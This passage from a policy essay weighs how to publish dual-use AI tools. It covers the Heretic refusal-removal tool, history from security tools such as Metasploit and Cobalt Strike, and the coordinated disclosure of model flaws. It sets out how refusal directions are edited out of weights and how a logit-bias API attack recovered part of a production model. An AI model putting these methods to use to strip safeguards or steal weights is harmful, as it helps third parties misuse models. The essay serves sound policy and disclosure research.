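The Heretic project ended in late 2026. Its GitHub repository was archived on 28 November. Police in Bhopal, India, found Weidmann dead at his home the next day and are investigating. Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead In Locked Room At Bhopal Home* (2026) reports that his final GitHub post discussed AI, individual freedom and independent thinking. In May he had told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available even if platforms took down abliterated models.

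An archived public repository stays public, as the open-source consultant Sumana Harihareswara (2025) explains in *Death of open projects and its rituals?*. GitHub adds a notice and stops people from filing new reports, but anyone can still retrieve the code and build on it. Archiving does end maintenance, so unless somebody updates a copy, Heretic may not work on new models that have a different internal design.

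If GitHub had deleted Heretic and every copy of it, fewer altered models would have been made afterward, but the thousands already made would have remained available. 10a Labs' figures suggest that production might have dropped from 338 originals a month to about 155 if all of Heretic's users had given up. The drop would presumably have been smaller, because some users would have gone back to older tools. The existing altered models would have become outdated as newer models improved.

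10a Labs doubts that taking down the models themselves achieves much. After the survey's data collection ended, one of the largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, which had included 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs states that copies of these models remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many can still be found. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to five other large platforms. The rest apparently had not, although people may hold private copies.

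A takedown can also reduce use of a model that remains obtainable. 10a Labs' data on applications suggest this, since developers mostly chose what Ollama made convenient. Many casual users might not bother to look for an uncensored model that was missing from the default list, though a determined attacker would still find it.

Redistribution is the obvious place to apply such pressure, because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The originals come from more than a thousand producers, 61% of whom have published only one. But one of the three accounts had published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were uncensored, so closing it would also have removed a great many ordinary models. Other people could also take over the compression, because the software is public and the largest account was already responding to users' requests.

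Closing Abliteration.ai, or making it check its customers, would affect every customer at once, but those with suitable hardware could still download an altered model and run it themselves.

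## The record of dual-use security tools

Refusal-removal tools have been in wide use for only about two years, a short time to judge the effects of publishing them. Security specialists have published dual-use tools, which test computer networks with methods that intruders also use, for more than thirty years. These specialists have tried staged release, fully open release and sale to approved buyers.

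### SATAN and a staged release in 1995

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, probed a computer network from the outside and listed its weak points. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote it for network administrators and included instructions for fixing what it found. It had no function for breaking in, but anyone with a powerful enough workstation could use it on someone else's network.

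On the day the tool was released in April 1995, The Independent quoted an industry newspaper that compared Farmer's actions to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Gallivan's *InternetWorld Diary* described the fear that a new wave of would-be hackers would break into universities, banks and corporations. Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics when the project became known.

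Farmer and Venema released the program in steps over 40 days. *Satan-where to find it*, circulated on a system administrators' mailing list, gave the schedule. Selected expert sites would get an early version on 24 February. On 15 March, selected major sites would get a second version and the public would get the documentation. The program would become public on 5 April.

Defenders used the time before the public release to prepare. The CERT Coordination Center, a US government-funded group that warns of security problems, examined the pre-release version and published an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the release. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *SATAN program may wreak havoc on Internet* (1995) reports that administrators at the University of Pennsylvania planned to scan their own network first thing on release day, to find its weaknesses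 before attackers did.

Reports from the time describe the fears about SATAN in more detail than its consequences, so we can't tell from them how many break-ins it caused or prevented. Some specialists objected that similar programs were already on the internet and that attackers had their own tools. If so, SATAN added little risk. Farmer and Venema never updated it, according to Day in Tech History's *April 5, 1995*, and the scanners Nessus and SAINT took its place.

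### Metasploit and open exploits

Metasploit went further than SATAN by distributing exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw to get into a computer. HD Moore started the project while working for a small security company that did penetration testing, which means testing customers' defences by attacking them. He found that most exploits on the internet were of little use for this work, because they lacked basic information and their settings were fixed to suit only one version of the target.

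Moore released the first version of Metasploit in October 2003 with 11 exploits, according to his *Metasploit and Money* (2010). The second version, in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, the programs that run on a computer once an exploit has broken into it. Experienced exploit writers dismissed it as a toy for unskilled attackers.

In The Decibel Podcast's *HD Moore, Founder and CEO of Metasploit/ RunZero*, Moore recalls that people at Microsoft threatened to end the company's partnership with his employer unless it fired him over Metasploit. His employer worried that a customer who had been hacked with a published exploit might sue. Criminals also attacked the project, because publication exposed flaws they had been using quietly and led companies to fix them.

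Moore believed that software companies would take security seriously only if exploits were public. He also thought it would be harder to prosecute someone over a tool the whole industry depended on than over one with a few private users. In an interview with Computerwoche, he said that every major security vendor tested its products with Metasploit, and that it put defenders on an equal footing with people who could already write exploits.

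One of Moore's examples supports both sides of the argument over publishing exploits. A friend at a company that made cash machines used an early Metasploit exploit to show colleagues that they needed to install Windows updates. The Blaster worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, later attacked the same flaw and, according to Moore, used Metasploit's payload. Moore also learned years later that some of the project's contributors, whom he had known only by pseudonyms, were working for cybercriminals.

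Metasploit's role in a larger worm, Conficker, is easier to trace. The security company Symantec, which called the worm Downadup, describes the sequence in *The Downadup Codex*, a 2009 collection of analyses. Attackers were already using a flaw in Windows when Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008. The first worms to exploit the flaw had little success because the available code worked mainly on Chinese versions of Windows. Metasploit's developers produced the most reliable public exploit, with settings for many versions and languages. About a month after the patch, Conficker appeared with routines from that exploit, and Symantec attributes its early spread partly to them. In one week, more than three million IP addresses contacted a server that Symantec had set up to count infections.

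Moore thought the press exaggerated Metasploit's part. In *Conficker Worm using Metasploit payload to spread*, Moore (2009) replied that the only Metasploit material in the worm was a technique for telling some versions of Windows apart, the default return addresses and some code for turning off a memory protection. This is compatible with Symantec's account. Return addresses are memory locations that vary between versions of Windows, and exploit writers have to find them by testing, so even a short list can save a lot of work.

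Every computer that Conficker entered through this flaw lacked a patch released weeks earlier. Infections began to fall in mid-February 2009, as administrators rushed to install the patch they had put off. By then, a second version of the worm was also spreading by guessing passwords and through removable drives, and neither method required anything from Metasploit.

Estimating how often published exploits lead to attacks requires data on many flaws, not a single worm. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) presents a method for forecasting which flaws attackers will use, and its possible predictors include whether a Metasploit exploit exists. Attackers had used 921 of the 25,159 flaws in its data, or 3.7%. But a published exploit may predict an attack without causing it, because researchers and criminals are both drawn to flaws in popular software.

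More recent figures suggest that public exploit code and attacks are only loosely linked. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that many flaws with public exploit code are never used in an attack, while many attacks use unpublished code. It examines products from the firms in Project Glasswing, an effort to use frontier AI for cyber defence, among others. By 28 October 2026, 4.61% of the flaws in the Glasswing firms' products had public exploit code, and attackers had used 1.83% of the flaws within 90 days of their publication. More than half of the flaws that attackers used were already under attack when they were published, so withholding exploit code after that date could not have prevented those first attacks.

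### Cobalt Strike and vetted sale

Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, lets security teams imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. They run its software on a computer inside the organisation and control it from a server outside, to see whether anyone notices. Criminals could use it in the same way, so its makers sold it only to vetted buyers.

Criminals obtained Cobalt Strike anyway. Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors* quotes a statement by Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals had stolen older versions "in rare circumstances" and made cracked copies, which run without a licence. A few thefts were enough because a cracked copy can be duplicated without limit. Attackers can also get past vetting without stealing the software. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers'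 methods, lists buying a licence and cracking a trial version.

In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool, against Ireland's public health service. Microsoft reports that the attackers had taken over more than 80% of the service's IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. It also estimates that hackers tried to infect about 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years.

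A comparison with Metasploit suggests that the vetting achieved little. The security company Recorded Future studied the servers that attackers used to control malicious software in 2020. IT Services Hungary's *Cybercriminals are using security tools to facilitate attacks* reports that the company found Cobalt Strike and Metasploit together accounted for more than a quarter of these servers, with Cobalt Strike at 13.5%. Cobalt Strike, which was restricted, therefore had a share similar to that of Metasploit, which was free. Vetting may still have reduced Cobalt Strike's share, since the two tools do different jobs and criminals may have wanted Cobalt Strike more.

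The restrictions also affected defenders. A specialist quoted in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) criticised Cobalt Strike's previous owner for limiting which security vendors could buy a licence. A vendor that can't get the tool has a harder time learning to detect it, while criminals can study their pirated copies. This is the leaked-tool case from the earlier worked release decision, in which gating did worse than open release.

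Action after release was more effective. In 2023 Fortra, which had bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, in a campaign against the cracked copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the campaign as both technical and legal. Police followed with Operation Morpheus, which the UK's National Crime Agency led with Europol's help from 24 to 28 June 2024. It targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them were offline by the end of the week. Police shut down some servers and told providers about others. According to ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline*, the partners shared almost 1.2 million technical traces of intrusions.

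In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that attackers' "dwell time" in the United States had dropped to less than a week, and largely credits automated notices to hosting providers.

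These are the seller's own figures, and they do not mean that attacks fell by 80%. Sharma reports in *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* that Recorded Future had already expected attackers to make more use of four newer open-source tools, including Sliver and Mythic. Some groups that gave up Cobalt Strike may have switched to other tools.

The licences did help with enforcement. Because every lawful user of Cobalt Strike had a licence, Fortra and its partners could ask a provider to remove a cracked copy without proving what its operator had done with it. Metasploit is free for anyone to use, so investigators cannot use the lack of a licence as grounds for removing it from a server.

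### What attackers take from public tools

Security practitioners have long disagreed about offensive security tools, published software that can carry out part of an attack. Critics argue that free tools save attackers from having to develop their own. Supporters reply that the tools help defenders learn new techniques and test their systems, and that they attract people to an understaffed profession. Litvak (2020) wrote in *Advanced Pasta Threat* that very little evidence existed for either view.

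Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to map which hacking groups used which open-source tools. He compiled each tool with many different settings to find the patterns of machine code it could leave in a finished program. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples, some of which other companies had already linked to particular groups. This method can reveal borrowed code that published reports on an attack do not mention.

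The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects in this way and added 29 script-based tools from earlier reports, for a total of 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129. Both articles name the same favourites, and the last two rows of this table come only from ZDNet.

| Kind of tool | What it does | Projects that attackers used most |
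|---|---|---|
| Memory injection | Runs code inside another program's memory | ReflectiveDllInjection, MemoryModule |
| Remote access | Controls a computer from a distance | Empire, PowerSploit, Quasar |
| Lateral movement | Spreads from one computer to others on the network | Mimikatz |
| Bypassing Windows account control | Gains administrator rights without the usual approval | UACME; some Asian groups preferred Win7Elevate |

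The public tools that attackers adopted most widely were those for memory injection and remote access. Attackers made little use of public tools for stealing passwords, and Litvak thought this was because criminal forums offered better ones. Withholding password-stealing tools would have hindered attackers very little. Attackers also rarely used tools that took a deeper understanding to operate, even powerful ones.

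Users of public security tools ranged from people who copied code without understanding it to state-sponsored groups. Skilled groups chose these tools partly to avoid being identified. For two years, Turla, one of the most sophisticated groups, used Metasploit to gain initial access to networks. If an attempt failed, investigators found only traces of a program that anyone could have used.

Litvak's map supports the critics on one point, that attackers of every level used code written by security researchers. It doesn't show how much time the code saved them or whether they would have given up without it. Litvak said that hard data on the benefits were missing. He was most doubtful about remote-access tools and the frameworks that control them, because they give an intruder almost everything needed in one package.

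The study also produced evidence for the supporters. Code patterns from a public tool can identify malware that contains it. In June 2020, Intezer used patterns from MemoryModule to find Lazarus group tools that almost no antivirus program had detected. Attackers can respond by changing the code. Trend Micro reports that when a tool is well known and often detected, attackers may encrypt it and load it with their own program. This takes some of the effort that the public tool was supposed to save.

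Litvak advised researchers to make their tools harder to use, or at least easy to recognise. Mimikatz, for instance, can forge login tickets that last ten years by default, an unusual lifetime that defenders can search for. Making a tool harder to use may deter beginners, but it also burdens defenders with little time or training.

### Penetration testing with AI agents

The newest security tools use AI agents to run older ones. HexStrike AI, released in 2025, lets agents operate more than 150 security programs. It is intended for penetration testers and bug bounty hunters. Shortly after its release, people on the dark web began discussing its use against three flaws in Citrix network equipment that had become public on 26 August, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025), a summary of research by the security company Check Point.

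The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, classifies HexStrike as having directly led to harm. Forum discussions show that criminals were interested in the tool, but people on such forums also boast, and Citrix systems can be attacked without it.

Villager, a similar tool from the Chinese-based group Cyberspike, combines an AI model from DeepSeek with a standard collection of penetration-testing programs. Straiker's *Cyberspike Villager* reports about 10,000 downloads in two months and warns that attackers could adopt the tool, as they did Cobalt Strike. The warning is a forecast by a company that sells AI security, and the download count does not show who used the tool.

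In documented criminal operations, attackers appear to have relied on more ordinary software. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that several operations relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, in campaigns lasting weeks. MITRE lists an AI-assisted breach of the Mexican government's systems in which the attacker used publicly available tools. If a general-purpose agent can operate existing programs, withholding a specialised product such as HexStrike removes some convenience but not the underlying ability. Anthropic can at least close the account of a customer it catches misusing the agent, which the developers of a downloadable tool can't do.

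### How far the comparison holds

Releasing security tools has been easiest to justify when someone could fix the flaws they exploited. Conficker's victims could fix the vulnerability by installing an update. Each fix also took a working method away from criminals, which is why some of them resented Metasploit. Publishing how refusal works does not lead to a similar fix for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Closed models are more like ordinary software, and a researcher can agree on a disclosure deadline with the developer.

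A staged release is more useful when defenders can fix the systems already in use. SATAN's 40 days' notice helped because network administrators could find and fix weaknesses before the public release. If Heretic's author had given Meta the same notice, Meta could have prepared its next model but could not have protected the Llama models already in circulation.

Network-testing tools also differ from Heretic in whether the possible victim can fix the problem. A bank that tests its own network would suffer from an attack and can order the repair. Someone who runs Heretic alters a model on their own computer, and the possible victim is a third party, such as the recipient of a scam message written with the model, who can't inspect it or restore its refusals. Auditing a closed model is closer to the bank's situation because the developer can act on what an auditor finds, although much of the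 harm from a missed fault may still fall on other people.

Detection was central to the action against Cobalt Strike. An intruder has to connect the software to a server, and investigators can search the internet for such servers and ask providers to remove them. An altered model on a private laptop needs no connection, so investigators can't find it this way. Hosted services such as Abliteration.ai run on providers' servers, so similar action could work against them.

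Altered models can still be recognisable as files, much as Litvak's tools were. With the simple weight edit described at the start, the difference between the altered matrix W′ and the original W is

W′ − W = −d(dᵀW)/(d·d)

where d is the direction that the edit removes. Every column of this difference is a multiple of d, a pattern that ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce. A website that hosts models could therefore subtract the original weights from an upload and look for it. More complicated edits would leave less obvious patterns, and compression would blur them by rounding the weights. The check would also do nothing about models that people alter and keep to themselves.

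The last difference is between finding a weakness and removing a protection. SATAN reported weaknesses in a network without changing it. Probes and SAEs also leave a model unchanged when an auditor uses them only to read it. Security specialists also publish tools that get past protections, such as UACME, and a company can run one on a test machine to check whether its monitoring raises an alarm. Refusal removal is less useful as a test. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that the safeguards of 13 models could easily be removed. Another altered copy of the same model adds almost nothing to that finding, but it remains available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

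Publishers of interpretability tools could act on this difference by releasing software that reads activations but has no automated function for editing refusal out of the weights. This would stop people who can't write that function themselves, though not competent programmers. Many people may lack that skill, since attackers seldom adopted the hard-to-understand tools in Litvak's study, and more people made uncensored models after Heretic automated the work.

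## Disclosing a flaw found inside a model

A published tool is available to everyone, but a flaw found with it affects particular models and may be fixable. Software security handles such flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately before publishing it. This works well for closed models, but several of its assumptions fail once a model's weights are public.

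### From report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which published the warning about SATAN in 1995, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and its disclosure policy set out the steps:

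1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning the company or project responsible for the product, or asks CERT/CC to help.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It may decline a valid report, for instance because the flaw is minor.
3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and passes on the details. It may also tell trusted experts, other vendors and operators of critical infrastructure.
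4. The vendor prepares a fix.
5. CERT/CC publishes a notice 45 days after it first tried to reach the vendor, whether or not a fix exists.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes sooner than the default 45 days if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if a fix requires hard changes, such as to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish information about fixes.

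Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix, then publishes the technical details. A vendor can get up to 14 extra days if it commits to releasing the fix within them. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has only 7 days. The 90-day limit was still in use in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

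The team has kept that public list since July 2025. It adds an entry within about a week of reporting a flaw, naming the vendor and product but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that fixes often have to pass through several companies. A chip maker may correct its software, but people who own devices with that chip remain exposed until the device maker adopts the correction and they install the update. The device maker can learn from an early announcement that a fix may be coming. Open-weight models have a similar supply chain, in which other people build on a developer's release.

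### The evidence for deadlines

Google's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the publication date. Vendors had taken over six months to fix many flaws and had never fixed some others. By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a fix. It reports that vendors fixed the other 95.5% "under deadline".

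This figure includes fixes from the 14-day extension. Of the 1,927 flaws handled since the extension became available in 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, but it had no comparison group, and some vendors might have become faster anyway.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service, to estimate how public disclosure affects patching. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and with immediate disclosure the patch came almost 29 days sooner. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster. They responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, and Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC's contacts with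 vendors and its analysis of the flaws may explain this difference.

The programming blog The Shape of Code (2016) questioned the popular belief that disclosing flaws publicly makes vendors fix them faster. It plotted how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws remained unpatched, using data for 2001 to 2003 that the same researchers had released. Such a plot can mislead if it doesn't account for severity. If researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix those first, publicly disclosed flaws will appear to get fixed more slowly even if publicity speeds up fixes.

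Publicity also affects attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. But the total volume of attacks did not change, according to a summary from a Temple University course. Attackers concentrated their activity in a shorter period, earlier in the flaw's life.

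A disclosure deadline is meant to speed up fixes without enabling early attacks. It pressures the vendor to fix the flaw before it is announced, and until then attackers have to find it themselves. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models the length of this protected period as a way to influence how quickly and how well the vendor builds the patch. A deadline may not speed up a fix for a model whose weights have been published, because the vendor may have no patch to offer.

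### A flaw in closed models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could recover part of a closed model's weights by sending it ordinary requests. The case closely fits the procedure for disclosing software flaws.

The last layer of a language model turns a list of h activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The scores therefore can't all vary independently, and the pattern in them reveals h. Suppose a model has only three tokens and h = 2, with activations a and b:

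scores = a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1) = (a, b, a + b)

The third score is always the sum of the first two. Someone who sees a few sets of scores can infer from this that two activations produced them. Carlini and colleagues did the same with thousands of answers, counting how many sets of scores they could collect before new ones became combinations of old ones. The same data also gave them WG, where W is the weight matrix of the last layer and G is an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

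OpenAI and Google showed customers the log-probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but let them add a bias to any token's score. An attacker could add large biases to other tokens to see their log-probabilities a few at a time, then correct for the bias.

The attack in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the whole last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation, of OpenAI's ada model for about $4 and its babbage model for about $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to protect OpenAI's weights. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but the attack was the first to extract precise information from a deployed language model.

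According to the web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers thought of the method in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They built a working attack in November. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers then published.

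OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand and confirmed that the results were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the value of h for GPT-3.5, and they agreed and deleted the data from the attack. Both companies limited customers' use of the bias and the log-probabilities together. The attack is about ten times cheaper when the two can be combined, so the change makes it more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting and was not vulnerable.

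Several circumstances made disclosure easy in this case. There were few providers, and each could change its service for all customers at once. Secrecy would not have lasted, because another group, Finlayson and colleagues, found the same flaw at about the same time. The researchers were also well connected, since nine of the fourteen worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI.

Carlini and colleagues still needed permission, and they tested the attack only on OpenAI's commercial models because they had no advance approval to test any other provider's. Less well-connected researchers may not get approval, and they could lose their accounts or face legal claims if they test without it. A provider could reduce this problem with a safe harbour, a standing promise not to act against researchers who follow published rules. The rules would have to explicitly allow research on model internals,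 because a contract's ban on "reverse engineering" could otherwise cover this work.

### Whom to tell about an open-weight model

Zou and colleagues told developers about their transferable attack strings before publishing them. Alice, however, did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its findings on altered models with the *Financial Times*. A developer notified of a flaw in an open-weight model can usually change only the next release.

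Project Zero's case for publishing flaws that vendors have failed to fix does not hold for refusal removal in an open-weight model. The team argues that publication gives attackers little short-term help, because a typical report covers only one part of an attack and the rest takes considerable skill to build. It also argues that users are exposed only briefly, because a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. But an attacker who has the refusal direction needs only the weights and a little code, and no patch will reach the copies already downloaded.

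When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes the details. This encourages software vendors to assess reports carefully, but if a finder applied the same rule to published weights, the flaws that nobody can fix would become public soonest.

Suppose a researcher uses a sparse autoencoder to study a popular open-weight model and finds a feature that responds to one odd phrase. When the phrase appears in a document, the model writes insecure code. The researcher should first confirm this in the model's output and repeat the test with similar phrases. The auditing games showed that readings of a model's internals can give false alarms, and a false report would waste the time of everyone who received it.

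If the flaw is real, several groups could do something about it before publication:

| Whom to tell | What they could do |
|---|---|
| The developer | Release corrected weights, and check its other models |
| Companies that host the model | Block the phrase for all their customers |
| Makers of popular altered or compressed copies | Rebuild their copies from the corrected weights |
| Developers of other models with the same flaw | Correct their own models |
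| The website that distributes the weights | Prepare a warning for the model's page and known copies |

People who run private copies can learn of the flaw only from a public announcement, because nobody has a list of them.

Telling this many people risks leaks and slower fixes. Project Zero has seen sharing lead to both, so it generally refuses to share reports with third parties, even those that a flaw affects. CERT/CC is more willing to tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. CERT/CC's approach fits open-weight models better, since the developer alone can protect so few users. The researcher could limit these risks by telling the developer first, the hosting companies once there is a tested filter to give them, and the makers of copies once there are corrected weights.

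Some invented figures show what a delay could achieve. Suppose that 70% of the model's use goes through hosting companies, all of which can block the phrase within 90 days. The other 30% is on private copies. Immediate publication would expose all use of the model, while publication after 90 days would expose 30%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each month that attackers find the flaw themselves. The chance that they have found it after three months is

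1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

and after a year it is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

Waiting another nine months would be hard to justify if it reduced the exposed share only from 30% to 25%, as a few private users moved to newer models. The delay would also keep the remaining private users from learning that they need to protect themselves. A deadline of about 90 days therefore makes sense for this flaw, even though many copies will never be fixed.

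The result is different if the flaw is a new way to remove refusals. Attackers run the model themselves, so a hosting company's filter does not affect them. Delaying publication gives the developer time to strengthen its next model, if a defence exists, but protects nobody from the current one. For this flaw, how much detail the researcher publishes matters much more than how long they wait to publish it.

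### Flaws that many models share

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 models they examined. A researcher who discovered something similar today would have to notify several developers, and other models that nobody had tested might also be vulnerable. The developers could also disagree about when to publish the finding, because one that hosts its model might be ready in a week while another might have to retrain.

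Security organisations sometimes allow more time for widespread flaws. Project Zero lists only 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, including one of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors across the computer industry. CERT/CC's longer schedule for changes to standards is another precedent, since retraining a family of models would also be hard. But a longer schedule is worthwhile only if it ends in a fix, and for Spectre and Meltdown, processor makers and software vendors could at least send updates to machines already in use.

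An AI equivalent of CERT/CC would help with these cases. It could keep contacts at developers, hosting companies and model-sharing sites, check reports, and set a disclosure date when the recipients disagreed on one. In Arora and colleagues' data, vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. This suggests that such a coordinator can be useful, although CERT/CC may also have chosen cases that vendors were likely to fix quickly.

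The coordinator would need reports it could check. A useful report would identify the exact weights file, the layer and the method, and describe how the model behaved when the researcher changed the activations. It would also list the related models the researcher had tested, including those without the flaw. For a closed model, the coordinator would need the developer's cooperation to repeat any test on the internals.

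### Publishing part of a finding

Researchers can disclose a flaw and its severity without publishing everything an attacker needs. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that makes benchmarks, took this approach with a test of jailbreak prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and the rules for releasing its results.

The benchmark tests eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when the requests were rewritten. These attacks use prompts rather than a flaw in the model's internals, but the question of what to publish is the same.

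Maple and colleagues publish each model's overall grade, the scoring rules and the results for each kind of harm averaged across all the models. They withhold the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. They also withhold each model's results for each kind of harm, which an attacker could use to choose a model for a particular purpose. MLCommons keeps the full evidence for approved auditors and researchers. A member organisation had reviewed the attack code by the time of publication.

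Maple and colleagues judged every decision to publish by the worst realistic harm, because nobody can take back a published result. They asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful purpose, and whether attackers lacked information or material resources. For weapons that could kill many people, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models.

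They reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation, which also received their closest scrutiny. Child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so they expect to publish those results in future. They withheld them this time because 24 requests were too few, and the automated judge made too many errors, to give a reliable margin of error. An inaccurate result could lead those organisations to focus on the wrong model.

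Withholding the prompts also protects the benchmark, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. This benefit would remain even if attackers gained nothing from publication. They may gain little from some of the material, because the attacks came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. But attackers could still save time by learning which of the many published techniques work best, and the controls withhold that information. The controls also prevent most outsiders from reproducing the results.

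Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, divides its tests for AI flaws by whether the attack techniques are public. Its AI security team, 0DIN, pays researchers who find ways to manipulate AI systems and turns their discoveries into automated tests called probes (these are attack prompts, not the classifiers described earlier). Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced a free scanner with 179 probes from the community and six from the paid programme. Customers of the paid Enterprise edition also get nearly 500 probes for techniques that 0DIN has not yet disclosed.

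Mozilla argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN only slightly stronger while leaving the wider internet weaker. It plans to release more probes as their disclosure proceeds. At launch, though, the public received six probes from the paid programme, while paying customers had access to about eighty times as many undisclosed ones. Early access can help a company that runs a chatbot block an attack before it becomes widely known. But a customer who can pay may not be able to fix the flaw or keep it secret, and the seller has a reason to delay publication if customers pay to know first. A fixed publication deadline for each probe would limit that incentive.

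Someone who finds a flaw in a model's internals could publish the size of the effect but withhold the activation direction and the method that found it, much as they might withhold a prompt. This can work if the finding took unusual skill, data or money. Withholding a refusal direction would do very little, because anyone with the weights can easily recompute it. It was more effective when Carlini and colleagues agreed to withhold the size of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had made the measurement expensive to repeat before the researchers published their method.

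## Rules of platforms, licences and law

Researchers who publish a tool are also subject to rules written by others. The website hosting the code has a content policy, the model may come with a licence, and criminal law or export controls may cover the tool. Most of these rules grew out of disputes over hacking software and are often a poor fit for removing a model's refusals.

### GitHub and dual-use code

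GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosted Heretic, rewrote its rule on attack code after a dispute over one exploit. In March 2021, hackers linked to the Chinese state were breaking into organisations through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. The researcher Nguyen Jang posted exploit code for the flaws, arguing that it would prompt organisations to patch, and GitHub removed it. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* quotes the company as saying that the code was for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively exploiting. GitHub then banned any content that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits".

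Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, argued that published exploit code can push organisations to install a patch. Other analysts replied that small organisations often can't patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary wanted researchers to study the exploit but publish only defensive advice based on it.

GitHub proposed new wording in April, and *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) invited comments until 1 June. The draft distinguished "actively harmful" content from code "at rest" that supports research. Security researchers were unhappy with it, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub’s Proposed Policy Updates*. In the final version, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits dual-use security tools and assumes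 that people post them with good intentions. The Hacker News (2021) attributed the change to criticism of the March removal.

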